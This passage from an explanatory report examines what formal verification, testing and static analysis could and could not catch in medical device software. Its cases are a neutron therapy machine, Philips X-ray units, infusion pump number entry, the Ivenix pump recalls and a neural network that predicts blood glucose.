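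For the proof in the first row, the team used a solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. They had it search for a software state and a sensor reading that together would fail to trigger shut-off; if the solver finds no such combination, none exists. This worked because the hospital's code avoids the EPICS features that let a program change its own structure while running, so it has finitely many possible states and always finishes handling each event. The model and all the tools total 2,700 lines, and the complete check took less than an hour on a laptop.

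### Faults in the neutron therapy software

The most alarming fault concerned the gantry, the arm that rotates around the patient. The software should have treated 0° and 360° as the same angle, but an arithmetic mistake made it treat any two angles as the same if they were equally far from 180°. A gantry at 200° therefore satisfied a prescription for 160°, and the beam could have come on from the wrong direction. The hospital's engineers found the fault early in the first production run of the new software. They told the researchers only that a bug existed, and the verifier then produced an example of it. The team would have caught the fault before the software entered use if they had finished the proof sooner.

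Another fault involved an EPICS operation that keeps part of a list and sets the rest to zero. According to the documentation, the part it keeps includes the item at the upper limit, but a bug in the installed version left that item out. The engineers had not known that the hospital's software worked correctly only because of this bug. After an upgrade to a corrected version, the software could have sent the wrong signal to the PLC and left the beam on.

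The researchers discovered the problem partly by luck, because they had built their verifier from the documentation and it did not match the software. If the hospital's programmers had also followed the documentation, their code would have passed verification and then failed on the real machine. A proof about a program also depends on an accurate description of the language the program is written in.

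The simplest tool found 59 references to items that did not exist in the program. Three came from a misspelled name that would have stopped the operator from seeing certain error messages, and three were harmless leftovers. The other 53 pointed to items in a separate installation and only needed labels. The team also corrected its own model, which included a PLC relay that did not exist. They noticed the mistake when they tried to attach evidence to the claim about the relay and could not find its number.

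The result still depends on several assumptions. Alloy checked sequences of up to ten events, which covered all known treatment scenarios. The checking tools themselves could contain bugs. For the components in the last row of the table, the tool confirmed only that an expert's statement was on file, and a person had to decide whether to believe it. The property also assumes that the prescription is correct, so a machine that satisfies it could still deliver a mistaken prescription.

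### Defect rates at Philips

The neutron therapy study shows what a small team could prove about one machine, but it does not measure whether formal methods reduce defects in commercial production. Osaiweran, Schuts and colleagues (2015) tried to measure this at Philips Healthcare in *Evaluating the effect of a lightweight formal technique in industry*. They studied an X-ray system that guides surgeons when they operate through small incisions, for example to place a stent.

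Philips used Analytical Software Design (ASD), a commercial method in which developers fill in tables instead of writing code. For every state of a component, they must specify a response to every possible event or declare that event illegal. An interface table describes the behavior other components can observe, and a design table describes how the component works internally. In the paper's example, a camera's interface table lists success and failure as possible outcomes of a request to switch on. The design table adds that the camera first checks its battery's status.

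A model checker then checks that the camera never gets stuck, never makes a call that the battery's interface forbids and always behaves as its own interface specifies. The checker needs only the battery's interface, not its internal design, which keeps each check manageable. The tool also generates the program from the design table, which avoids errors from translating it by hand. But the list of checks is fixed, so developers cannot add their own, such as a check that X-rays stop when the surgeon releases a pedal.

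Five developers with little background in formal methods built two new software units between January and August 2011. One managed requests for X-rays from pedals and hand switches, and the other exchanged patient and examination data with another part of the system. They used ASD for the control logic and wrote the remaining code by hand. Osaiweran and colleagues counted the coding defects that came to light during in-house testing:

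| Unit | Code | Lines | Defects | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray requests | Generated with ASD | 14,006 | 13 | 0.93 |
| X-ray requests | Handwritten | 5,784 | 10 | 1.73 |
| Data exchange | Generated with ASD | 25,238 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Data exchange | Handwritten | 9,489 | 18 | 1.90 |
| Both | Generated with ASD | 39,244 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Both | Handwritten | 15,273 | 28 | 1.83 |

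The generated code had about a fifth as many defects per line. The 13 defects in the X-ray request unit were cases where the software did something its users did not expect. For example, after someone pressed and released several pedals and switches, one type of X-ray stopped when it should have resumed. None of the 13 involved components that got stuck or made illegal calls, because the tool had ruled those out.

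Half of the 14 defects were in one component with 16 states, 23 kinds of event and 10 variables. In four of the seven, the developers forgot to update a variable before the component changed state, and in another they forgot to store a value. The other two came from missing requirements. This component had about 1.4 defects per 1,000 lines, not much lower than the rate for handwritten code. The developers fixed some of its defects by adding more variables and table rows, which made it even more complicated.

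### Cost and fairness

The ASD components took 2,378 hours, at a rate of 16.5 lines of code per hour. Both units together, including the handwritten code and general overhead, took 5,701 hours, at 9.6 lines per hour. Philips normally expected about 2 lines per hour. It is unclear whether the published totals include the team's preparation, which consisted of a one-week course and then a good deal of time learning that its usual object-oriented designs did not suit the method. Some checks also ran so long that the developers had to redesign components. One component of only 951 lines had 44 million states and took nearly two hours to check.

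Counting lines makes ASD look better on both defect rate and productivity, because generated code is usually longer than equivalent handwritten code. Osaiweran and colleagues cite two projects with other tools where developers estimated the difference. In one, 8,000 generated lines were equivalent to about 3,500 handwritten lines, and in the other, 158,000 were equivalent to about 60,000. If the Philips code was inflated to a similar degree, its defect rate would be 0.8 to 0.9 per 1,000 equivalent handwritten lines, and its productivity would be 6 to 7 lines per hour. Both figures would still be better than those for the handwritten code and the Philips norm. In the X-ray request unit, however, the adjusted defect rate would be above 2, worse than the handwritten code's 1.73.

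The same five people produced both kinds of code in the two units, which removes one common source of bias. But they used ASD for control logic and handwritten code to process data and connect the new components to older ones. Some of that connecting code was necessary only because of ASD, so its defects are partly attributable to the method. Osaiweran and colleagues also left out errors that developers found while joining generated code to older code, because they considered these part of normal debugging.

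The data exchange unit may have succeeded partly because several teams had carefully examined its main interface and because its behaviour was much simpler than the other unit's. Comparisons with the rest of the X-ray system are also inconclusive. Six other handwritten units had between 0 and 5.5 defects per 1,000 lines, but they came from earlier products, and some had hardly changed. A fair test would have two similar teams build the same component, one with ASD and one without.

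There is little other evidence from device makers. *Experience report on developing the Front-end Client unit* (Groote, Osaiweran and Wesselius, 2011) reports 11 coding errors in 28,000 lines of an earlier Philips unit built with ASD, almost the same rate as in the later study. In *Safety analysis of software components of a dialysis machine using model checking*, Harrison, Drinnan and colleagues used model checking in the risk analysis of a new dialysis machine for children, but they aimed to check its risk controls, not to compare defect rates. Osaiweran and colleagues searched for industrial projects with published defect or productivity figures and found 13 going back to the late 1980s, none of them a medical device. Companies whose projects went badly may have been less willing to publish.

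The Philips results make it likely that ASD reduced defects overall, perhaps by half, but they do not show that it would help equally with every component.

### Inside and outside the interface

ASD would have forced the Therac-25's programmer to consider the event that led to the deaths in Tyler, because a table for setting the magnets would have needed a response to "operator edits the prescription" in every state, including the seconds while the magnets were changing. The programmer could still have entered the wrong response, such as clearing a flag too early. That mistake is much like the forgotten updates at Philips, which passed all of ASD's fixed checks. To catch it, someone would have had to state a safety property for the whole machine, as Pernsteiner and colleagues did.

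Such a property can cover every component, but it is only as accurate as the claims about each one. At Philips, components with checked interfaces fitted together with little trouble, while connections to unmodelled code caused errors and delays. The Washington team could at least write down what it assumed about its unmodelled parts. For the Therac-25, it might have written that the dose chambers give accurate readings, and a sceptical reviewer might have asked what the chambers would show if the beam was far too concentrated. But if an expert's signature had counted as evidence, AECL could probably have supplied one, since its staff had assured a hospital in writing that an overdose was impossible.

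The Therac-20's protective circuits worked without anyone knowing about the bug. Their designers had to foresee that the beam might not spread properly, but not why. This advantage depends on keeping the circuits independent of the program. In *The Therac-25* (2017), which revisits the case 30 years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that are still in use.

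## A proof about number entry on an infusion pump

The proof about the neutron therapy machine assumed that the prescription in its computer was correct. On an infusion pump, a nurse usually types in the prescription, and faulty software can turn the key presses into a different number. Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, looked for such faults in the source code of a real pump. Two of the five authors worked at the FDA. Pumps were a good choice because the FDA had counted 87 infusion pump recalls from 2005 to 2009 and thought many of the problems came from poor design and engineering.

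### How 100.1 became 1001

The pump has a number pad with a decimal point and a clear key. Its software handles one keypress at a time:

- Until the user enters a decimal point, the software multiplies the current value by 10 and adds the new digit. Pressing 7 after 1 gives 17.
- After a decimal point, it adds new digits as tenths and then hundredths.
- It accepts no value above 1200.
- Values below 10 can have two decimal places, values from 10 up to 100 can have one, and values of 100 or more can have none.
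- It ignores the decimal point key if the value is already 100 or more, or if the number already has a point.

Suppose a nurse keys 100.1. The value is 100 after the first three digits, and the software ignores the decimal point. It then treats the final 1 as another whole-number digit and calculates 100 × 10 + 1 = 1001. This is within the limit of 1200, so the pump accepts it without a warning, and the patient could receive ten times the intended amount.

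If the nurse keys 200.1, the same steps give 2001. This is over the limit of 1200, so the pump rejects it with the message "HIGH". The rejection prevents the overdose, but the message is misleading because 200.1 is well below the limit, and the pump accepts both 200 and 201. Masci and colleagues thought a user might conclude that the pump was broken.

For numbers with one decimal place, the silent error affects every value from 100.1 to 119.9, and the "HIGH" message starts at 120.1. Under the same rules, even 100.0 would become 1000.

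The study found two more faults. The pump accepted 9.9.1 as 9.91, although the user might have meant 99.1 and pressed the decimal key one extra time. It also stored 10.09 as 10, because it allowed only one decimal place in that range and dropped the 9 without a warning.

### Turning a design principle into logic

The researchers used PVS, a theorem prover, which cannot read C++ directly. They therefore translated the part of the program that handles the number pad, about 2,000 lines, by hand. In the translation, the state of the pump consists of five items: the text on the display, the stored value, whether the number has a decimal point, how many decimal places it has, and whether the pump is showing an error. Each C++ function became a PVS function that takes one state and returns the next. In words, the function for the decimal point key is:

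*If the pump is not showing an error, the number has no point yet and the value is below 100, add the point. Otherwise, leave the state unchanged.*

They then needed a property to prove. They started from two principles of human factors, the study of how people use equipment and how its design leads them into mistakes. Consistency means that the same action should have the same result in equivalent situations. Feedback means that users should be able to tell what they have done and what came of it. Neither is precise enough for a theorem prover, so the researchers wrote a narrower rule for the decimal point key:

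*For every reachable state s, if pressing the decimal point key in s leads to state s′, then in s′ either the number has a decimal point or the pump is showing an error.*

A reader who compared this rule with the function above might spot the conflict in the word "otherwise". The prover had to check every case, including whether the pump could reach a state that breaks the rule.

### From a failed proof to a key sequence

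The pump has too many possible key sequences to examine one by one. Masci and colleagues instead sorted its states into groups, using a method called configuration diagrams that the computer scientist John Rushby had proposed:

1. Describe a group of states that includes the starting state. Here, the group contained values below 100 with no decimal point and no error. Use PVS to check the rule for the whole group.
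2. List the conditions under which a keypress leads out of the group, and have PVS prove that the list covers every case.
3. For each condition, have PVS work out what one keypress does, using symbols instead of particular numbers. A digit that brings the value to 100 or more, for example, leads to a new group.
4. Repeat this for each new group until no more appear.

If the rule holds in every group, it holds after any number of keypresses. It failed in the group of values of 100 or more, where pressing the decimal point left the pump in the same group, with no decimal point and no error. The researchers proved twenty theorems in reaching this result.

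The researchers traced paths through the diagram by hand to find key sequences to test on the real pump. One was 1, 0, 0, point, 1. When the display shows 10, pressing 0 moves the pump into the group of larger values, and pressing the decimal point and then 1 keeps it there. When the researchers entered the sequences on the pump, it made the errors they had predicted.

They preferred theorem proving to model checking because a model checker usually needs a simplified model, and a crude simplification produces many errors that the real device would never make. *Verification of User Interface Software* (Harrison, Masci and colleagues, 2017) describes a related difficulty with another commercial pump. A model checker could analyse how the pump moved between modes, such as infusing and paused, but adding full number entry made the model too large for it, so Harrison's team switched to PVS.

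But testing could also have found the 100.1 fault. Under the pump's rules, the display can show only about 3,000 values: 1,000 below 10, another 900 below 100, and 1,101 from 100 to 1200. An automated test could press every key at each of these values in a few tens of thousands of keypresses. The fault also requires only two conditions, a value of at least 100 and a decimal point, so it is the kind Wallace and Kuhn expected pairwise testing to expose. For either test, someone would still have to decide what the pump should do when it receives a decimal point it cannot use.

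### Why the program could pass other proofs

The programmers had deliberately made the code check that the value was below 100 before accepting a decimal point. A proof that the pump never stores a value above 1200 would have succeeded, and so would a proof that no stored value of 100 or more has a fractional part, since 1001 satisfies both rules. Masci and colleagues note that the faults came from combinations of features that were individually harmless.

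The fault counted as an error only after the researchers added a rule about users to the specification. The FDA later wrote in its advice to pump makers that hazards of this kind "can exist even when a pump operates in accordance with its specifications". The researchers supplied the missing requirement from what they knew about human error, and PVS then showed where the pump violated it. This is a success for formal verification, because a proof about code usually misses faults in requirements, but it depended on the researchers knowing which requirement to add.

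The new rule had gaps of its own. Applying it to the published translation of the code shows that it covers only two of the four faults:

| Keys pressed | Value stored | Message | Breaks the decimal point rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.1 | 1001 | None | Yes |
| 200.1 | Rejected | "HIGH" | Yes |
| 9.9.1 | 9.91 | None | No, because the number already has a point |
| 10.09 | 10 | None | No, because the pump accepts the point and drops a later digit |

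Masci and colleagues explain that the same two principles can produce similar rules for other parts of the pump's behaviour. A broader rule could require the pump either to store exactly the number the user keyed or to show a warning. This would cover all three silent faults if it treated 9.9.1 as an invalid number. It would not cover 200.1, because the pump does show a warning there, but the wrong one. Catching that fault would need another rule about the warning's content.

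Masci's *A preliminary hazard analysis for the GIP number entry software* later listed 53 design errors that could lead users to enter or read a number wrongly. The sources included incident reports, design standards and studies of commercial pumps. Some of the errors are easy to express in logic, such as a pump silently changing 50 to 10 because 10 is the maximum. Others depend on what people see. If a pump labels the volume to be infused "VTBI", a nurse could read "VTBI 9 mL" as "VTBI 19 mL" because the I looks like a 1. A leading zero, which caused trouble on the Ivenix pump in 2025, can make 09 look like 0.9. Software can check that a display never shows a leading zero, but only after someone has learned that leading zeros confuse people. Masci cautions that the list is not exhaustive.

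Harrison and colleagues took their requirements from the FDA's draft requirements for pumps. They removed ambiguities from the English, then restated each requirement in terms of the particular pump. Both stages could involve discussions with human factors specialists and the regulator to make sure that the logic still expressed the requirement's purpose.

The researchers did not have the pump's source code, so they also had to show that their model behaved like the pump. They gave the model checker statements they expected to be false, such as that the pump never does something it plainly can do. The checker produced a sequence of actions that disproved each statement, and the researchers could compare that sequence with records from the actual device.

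### Similar faults on other devices

Masci and colleagues tried their key sequences on a pump from a second manufacturer and saw similar faults. In a later, wider study, *Using PVSio-web to demonstrate software issues in medical user interfaces*, Masci, Oladimeji and colleagues describe about 30 design issues in nine devices from six manufacturers, all reproducible on the real devices. In one, an entry of 100.1 again became 1001. The researchers attributed the issues to incomplete or mistaken requirements and to designs that ignored well-known usability advice. They also built on-screen copies of the devices from their PVS models so clinicians could press the buttons and see the faults without reading any logic.

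Another issue was "rollover", in which one extra press takes a setting from its minimum to its maximum, or the reverse. In March 2014 the manufacturer Medtronic warned that users of an insulin pump had accidentally programmed the maximum dose in this way. In one case this caused severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. Number entry faults can therefore injure people, but this is not evidence that formal verification has prevented any injuries, which the 2014 study did not try to measure.

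### What the study could not establish

The hand translation could have introduced mistakes. The researchers guarded against false alarms by trying the key sequences on the real pump, where a fault that existed only in the translation would not have appeared. This check could not reveal faults in the C++ code that the translation had accidentally corrected. The researchers also lacked the library code that the program relied on, and acknowledged that this could hide faults or create false ones.

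The arithmetic also differed, because PVS works with exact numbers while C++ rounds many decimals. The translation limited the range of the numbers, but that alone would not reproduce the rounding, so a fault caused by rounding could have gone unnoticed.

Masci and colleagues completed only part of the diagram and part of the proofs. That was enough to find faults, because one failing key sequence proves that a fault exists, but they could not rule out others, even in the 2,000 lines they studied.

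They also kept the pump's identity secret and disguised some details. They disclosed only that the pump was no longer on sale in the United States. Outsiders therefore cannot search the FDA's databases for injuries linked to it, or find out whether the manufacturer corrected the software.

The danger in practice would depend on whether the nurse noticed 1001 on the display and on what other safeguards the pump had. "Smart" pumps can alert nurses to unusual values. Like the protective circuits on the Therac-20, such an alert could work even if no one knew about the bug. But UK hospitals used smart pumps only occasionally, according to *Infusion pumps*, a summary by CHI+MED, the British research project behind these studies.

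### What the FDA did with this work

The FDA set up a forensic software unit in 2004 in response to a growing number of software recalls, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Finds Many Possibly Life-Threatening Medical Equipment Malfunctions Result From Software Problems*. Its software engineering laboratory later worked on the Generic Infusion Pump project with the University of Pennsylvania and a Fraunhofer research centre in Maryland. The FDA wanted to give manufacturers safety models and reference specifications that they could adapt to verify their own pumps. A manufacturer would first check the model, then prove that its software conformed to it.

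Shared specifications could help prevent missing rules, because a manufacturer that starts from a common list is less likely to forget a rule about the decimal point. Masci's list of 53 design errors contributed to this effort. Manufacturers that used the shared specifications would still have had to convince the FDA that their own pumps were safe.

The agency also used static analysis to investigate failures. Medical Design Briefs' *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects* describes how FDA investigators analysed 200,000 lines of code from a device that had failed in use. The manufacturer knew of 118 bugs from complaints. The tool found 82 of them, or about 70%, along with 45 errors that nobody had reported. An executive of the company that sells the tool wrote the article, and it does not say how serious the 45 errors were.

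The tool looks for general programming errors, such as writing data outside the allocated memory. It would probably have missed the 100.1 fault, because code that ignores a keypress is still valid C++.

In 2010 the FDA began a campaign to make pumps safer. It offered to review manufacturers' software before they applied for clearance. It also tried out safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a device is acceptably safe for its stated use. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the trial covered 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but more pumps won clearance and fewer manufacturers withdrew their submissions. The FDA's review time did not change significantly. These results do not show whether the pumps harmed fewer patients.

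The campaign led to the FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which advises manufacturers on what to submit. The FDA recommends a safety case, a static analysis of all the pump's software, and a test with users to confirm the interface design. It does not ask for formal proof in the sections on software and use. Even the static analysis is optional, because the FDA defines "should" in its guidance as "suggested or recommended, but not required".

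Raoul Jetley, an FDA researcher who worked on the generic models and static analysis, had described this policy to Medical Device Network. The agency encouraged static analysis but would "not mandate the use of a particular technique", as long as manufacturers could show their devices were safe and effective. Jetley also said device makers had been slower than the car, aerospace and rail industries to adopt such methods.

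The FDA's list of publications from its laboratory ends in 2014 with two papers by Masci and colleagues. Harrison and colleagues continued the research, but in 2017 they reported that industry had been slow to verify user interfaces formally, and blamed a lack of practical guidance. They also considered it an open question whether device companies could do this kind of analysis themselves. The FDA still lists its 2014 pump guidance as final. In 2023 it added a note about newer advice on software documentation, but it does not require proofs like the one about the decimal point for clearance.

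## Successive software recalls of the Ivenix infusion pump

The Ivenix infusion pump reached the market five years after the FDA's 2014 advice to pump makers, which its developers set out to follow. Since 2023 the manufacturer has released five software versions to correct earlier faults, and each version later had its own recall. The FDA described the faults in enough detail to judge which methods might have caught them.

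### Testing before clearance

The pump draws fluid from up to two containers and delivers from one at a time. The FDA cleared it on 7 June 2019. According to Innolitics' *K183311 · Ivenix, Inc.*, a copy of the clearance summary, the company submitted a safety case and followed IEC 62304 and the FDA's guidance on software validation. Integrated Computer Solutions, a contractor, reports in *Metrics of a Medical Device Success Story* that the project took 88 person-years and that the safety case filled 918 pages. It also reports that engineers ran more than 6,600 unit tests and 500 system tests, plus accelerated tests equivalent to 1.1 million hours of pump use.

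Neither document mentions formal proof or covers later software versions. Judgements about what each method could have found are therefore based on the descriptions of the faults, not on knowledge of how the company checked its software.

### From version 5.8.0 to version 5.10.2

Fresenius Kabi bought Ivenix in 2022. That September it recalled the pump's software because screens could freeze and interrupt infusions. Fierce Biotech's *Fresenius Kabi faces another Class I recall of Ivenix infusion pump* reports that this had happened four times. The table lists the main software recalls since then.

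| Software recalled | Start | Class and number | Example of a fault | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5.8.0 | 10 May 2023 | II, Z-1283-2024 | False alarm during start-up | 5.8.0 |
| 5.8.0 | March 2024 | I | Wrong or delayed doses | 5.9.1 |
| 5.9.1 and earlier | 30 August 2024 | I | Unresponsive screen | 5.9.2 |
| 5.9.2 and earlier | 10 January 2025 | I, Z-1019-2025 | Failure after 70 presses of one button | 5.10 |
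| 5.10.1 and earlier | 14 November 2025 | I, Z-0885-2026 | Shutdown without battery warnings | 5.10.2 |
| 5.10.2 | 6 May 2026 | I, Z-2223-2026 | Shutdown after a false battery reading | Expected July 2026 |

Most of these details come from the FDA. The date for version 5.8.0 is from EMDT's *Fresenius Kabi USA Infusion Pump Software Recall Declared Class I*, and the number for 5.10.1 is from RegDataLab's *Z-0885-2026 Class I Ongoing* (2025), which republishes FDA data. A further Class II action in November 2025 only drew attention to the instructions for programming an infusion by its duration.

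Several of the recalls cover a version "and earlier", so some faults may have gone unnoticed through several updates that did not cause them. The one clear case of an update adding a fault is 5.10.2, which the FDA says "introduced an anomaly". The agency also gave "Software Design Change" as the cause of the January 2025 recall in its *Class 1 Device Recall Ivenix Infusion System (IIS), LVP Software; LVPSW0005* (2025). This suggests that an earlier update created at least one of the faults, but the record does not identify which one.

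The same record lists 23 "systems", and the one for 5.10.2 lists 32. But the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall The Large Volume Pump of the Ivenix* (2026) describes a recall of 18,444 installed pumps over breakable loading levers. Each "system" is probably one customer's whole installation, so the two software recalls affected far more than 23 and 32 pumps.

### Seventy presses of Pause Audio

In versions up to 5.9.2, the pump could stop working if someone silenced an alarm with Pause Audio 70 or more times. The patient might then receive too little of a drug or receive it late. In its *Update on Alert*, the FDA told hospitals that could not yet install version 5.10 to restart any pump that was alarming frequently. This advice suggests that each pause used up a resource, such as memory, that only a restart restored, although the FDA did not give the cause.

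Suppose each press adds an entry to a list with room for 69 entries, and nothing ever removes one. A sound static analyser could catch this fault because it would find no limit on the number of entries and flag a possible overflow. Bounded model checking, which explores every sequence of events up to a chosen length, would report no problem unless that length allowed 70 presses.

An engineer could find the fault without guessing the number or pressing the button 70 times. The engineer would try to prove that if the list has room before a press, it still has room afterwards. The proof would fail when the list has one free space, because a press fills it.

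A simple test script could also have pressed the button a hundred times, but someone would have had to think of it. Pairwise testing would not normally include repetition. According to the previous recall notice, the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* for version 5.9.1, the pump could also stop working after repeatedly failing to get a network address. The two faults may have had different causes, but the earlier one was a good reason to look for other actions that fail when repeated. The FDA's 2014 guidance had listed memory leaks and overflows among possible software hazards.

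### Two events at the same moment

The other fault in 5.9.2 involved the pump's two fluid sources. A nurse might run saline as the primary infusion and interrupt it with an antibiotic as the secondary. The nurse enters a volume for each infusion, and the pump counts it down to zero.

If the nurse started the secondary infusion at the exact moment the primary one finished, the pump delivered the secondary and then resumed the primary at its programmed rate until someone stopped it or the bag was empty. For example, if the nurse had programmed a primary infusion of 250 ml from a one-litre bag at 125 ml per hour, the pump could deliver the remaining 750 ml in the six hours after the secondary infusion ended. The patient would then receive four times the intended volume.

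This fault is a good candidate for model checking, like the race condition in the Therac-25. The required property is easy to state: the pump never delivers more of a fluid than the programmed volume without a new instruction. A tester might start thousands of secondary infusions without hitting the instant that triggers the fault.

The model would still need enough detail to let the nurse press the button between the steps the software takes when the primary infusion finishes. The real software may take several, such as setting the remaining volume to zero, recording that the infusion is complete and changing the screen. If the model treated them as a single step, the nurse could start the secondary infusion only before or after that step, and both orders might work correctly.

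Hospitals could avoid the fault by starting the secondary infusion only while some primary fluid remained to be infused. Fresenius Kabi had reported no injuries or deaths from either fault in this recall.

### Why 0010 differed from 10

Version 5.10 corrected those two faults, but in November 2025 the company recalled version 5.10.1 and all earlier versions. One reason was a fault in how the pump handled rates entered with two leading zeros, such as 0010. If such a rate exceeded the hospital's limit for that drug, pressing "Back" or "OK" froze the interface. If this happened while a user was changing the rate during treatment, the infusion could stop.

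The method Masci and colleagues used on an earlier pump could have found this fault. A suitable rule would be that "Back" and "OK" always lead to a working screen, whatever the user has typed. To prove it, engineers would have to include both the displayed text and the number's value in their model, as the earlier PVS model did. 0010 and 10 have the same value, so a model that stored only the value could not contain the fault.

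Testing might also have caught the failure, which required two unusual conditions, leading zeros and an excessive rate, followed by an ordinary keypress. A pairwise test could have combined the two conditions, but only if the tester had thought to vary leading zeros. A proof covering every possible entry would not have depended on anyone thinking of them.

In April 2026 Fresenius Kabi warned hospitals not to use pumps that had been dropped, because a loosened cable could make the touchscreen register random touches. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* for that problem lists two serious injuries. Analyzing the number-entry code alone would not have found the loose cable, because even a complete proof about number entry would assume that the touches come from the user.

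### Batteries that ran out early

The more serious fault in 5.10.1 may have been its battery estimate. After long periods on battery power, the pump could overestimate how much charge was left and shut down without the usual warnings at 30, 15, 5 and 1 minutes. Pumps with more heavily used batteries were more susceptible. By 18 November 2025 the company had reported two serious injuries and no deaths, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* for this version. The agency did not say whether the battery fault or the frozen interface was involved.

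The pump's method of estimating charge is not public, but a simplified design shows the problem. Suppose a new battery lasts 240 minutes and the software subtracts the minutes used. A worn battery with 70% of its original capacity lasts only 168 minutes. When it runs out, the software still calculates that 72 minutes remain, so it has not given even the 30-minute warning. In this design, the warning never appears if the battery has lost more than an eighth of its capacity.

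Engineers could prove that the software sounds an alarm whenever its estimate of the remaining battery time falls to 30 minutes. That proof would be correct for both the new battery and the worn one. To prove that the nurse gets 30 minutes' warning, they would also have to assume that the estimate is never too high, and whether that is true depends on how batteries age.

Formal analysis could still have drawn attention to the assumption about battery capacity. If engineers let the capacity take any value from 60% to 100% in the model, a model checker would find a case where the pump shuts down without warning. They would then know that the software had to measure capacity or allow for its loss. But they would have to choose the range from tests on worn batteries.

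### The fault introduced by the correction

Fresenius Kabi released version 5.10.2 to fix both problems. It also told hospitals to check each pump's "battery health" after the update and replace both batteries if the figure was 70% or less.

The new software could report a false battery reading, typically 69%, and set off a depleted-battery alarm. The pump would then shut down within five minutes unless someone connected it to mains power. The company wrote to hospitals on 30 April 2026, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* for version 5.10.2. The agency's database entry, *Class 1 Device Recall LVP software of the Ivenix Infusion System (IIS)* (2026), lists 6 May as the recall's start date.

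A correction meant to prevent shutdowns without warning had introduced shutdowns that might be unnecessary. Version 5.10.1 violated the property that the pump always gives a warning before its battery runs out. Proving that property would not have ruled out the fault reported in 5.10.2, because the pump does sound an alarm. Engineers would also have needed to prove that the pump never shuts down for lack of power while its battery can still run it.

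That second property again depends partly on the battery. But a false reading that is usually the same number looks more like a programming error than natural variation between batteries. The software might, for example, substitute a fixed value when a measurement is missing. If it did something like that, a proof or static analysis of the code might have found the error. The FDA's stated cause, "Software design (manufacturing process)", neither confirms this explanation nor rules it out.

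The company advised hospitals to keep the pumps plugged in at all times and to plan for access to power whenever they moved a patient. Hospitals had received similar advice before installing version 5.10.2. The FDA expected another update in July 2026. On 24 September, GMJ News' *Fresenius Kabi Issues Software Correction for Ivenix Infusion Pumps Over Battery Display* (2026) still repeated the advice to keep pumps plugged in until the corrective update was installed, and it did not name a new version.

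Hospitals may still have been right to install version 5.10.2. The company had linked two serious injuries to the faults that version corrected, and none to the new fault by 30 April. These numbers are too small to show which version was safer, but leaving known faults in place also carries a risk.

### What happens to the evidence after an update

A software update can invalidate evidence about parts of the program that nobody meant to change. Suppose engineers had proved that number entry in version 5.10.1 never stores a number the user did not enter, and version 5.10.2 changed only the battery code. The proof would apply to 5.10.2 only if the new battery code could not alter the stored number or otherwise interfere with number entry. Someone would have to check this, even though the number-entry code was identical.

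Records of how the original software was checked can also be lost. *Fresenius Kabi AG* (2024), an FDA warning letter, describes a 2023 inspection of the Ivenix plant. A supplier had reviewed the code connected with the 2022 recall, but the supplier had since gone out of business and no documentation of the review remained. The company had not added a known slow start-up problem to its analysis of software failures. It had also changed the design in response to reliability tests without verifying or validating the change. These findings predate the three most recent recalls and do not show what caused them.

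The FDA's 2014 guidance recommends that manufacturers maintain a pump's safety case throughout its life. The agency expects most changes to infusion pumps to need a new 510(k) clearance. The FDA's records for the January 2025 and May 2026 recalls both cite the original 2019 clearance, which has no approved plan for later changes, but they do not show whether the company sought another clearance for any of the updates. A competitor, Baxter, sought a new clearance for software changes that addressed two recalls of its own pump, according to Innolitics. Arnett, a medical technology journalist, reports that the FDA warned another manufacturer, ICU Medical, for changing two pumps, including their software, without the required submissions.

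Automated proofs could make some of this work easier. The full check on the neutron therapy machine in Seattle was quick enough for engineers to repeat after every change. But repeating it would test only the properties they had already written down. For version 5.10.2, the pump's engineers would also have had to ask what the pump would do if its new battery-health figure was wrong.

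## What can be proved about a neural network that predicts blood glucose

A nurse decides how much drug an Ivenix pump delivers, but in automated insulin delivery, software decides the dose every few minutes. Some research systems base the dose on a neural network's prediction of the patient's blood glucose. These networks are small enough to check exhaustively, and one property they should have is easy to state, so they are a good test of what formal verification can do for a learned component.

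### From sensor to dose

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over time. Too much can push glucose low enough to cause a coma or death. An automated system, often called an artificial pancreas, repeats four steps:

1. A sensor measures glucose, typically every five minutes.
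2. A model of the patient's body predicts where glucose is heading.
3. A controller compares possible doses by their predicted results and picks one.
4. The pump delivers the dose, and later readings gradually show its effect.

The learned component is the model in step 2. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, trained such models on patient data and used an optimisation program to choose doses from their predictions. The choice depends on how the predicted glucose changes with the dose. A network can forecast well on past records and still get the effect of a dose change wrong.

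Insulin dosing mistakes are hard to reverse. Insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working and can stay active for more than seven hours, according to *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020). The commercial systems the paper describes could not deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose, so a patient who had received too much insulin had to drink juice or take sugar in some other form.

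### How an accurate network can be wrong about insulin

Kushner and colleagues wanted to verify that, all else being equal, more insulin never raises the predicted glucose. If a network breaks this rule, the controller could respond to low glucose by giving more insulin.

A network could easily learn this mistake from ordinary patient records. People usually take a large dose just before a meal. The meal raises their glucose, and the insulin brings it down only an hour or two later. If the record leaves out the meal, it contains only a large dose followed by a rise in glucose, and training fits the network to that pattern.

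A toy network with one neuron shows how such an error can stay hidden. Let *g* be current glucose and *u* the insulin dose, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

*predicted glucose = ReLU(g − 0.5u) + 0.1u*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. If *g* is at least 0.6, then *g* − 0.5*u* is at least 0.1, so ReLU has no effect. The prediction is then *g* − 0.4*u*, which always falls as insulin rises. At *g* = 0.2, the result is different:

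| Insulin *u* | 0.2 − 0.5*u* | After ReLU | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
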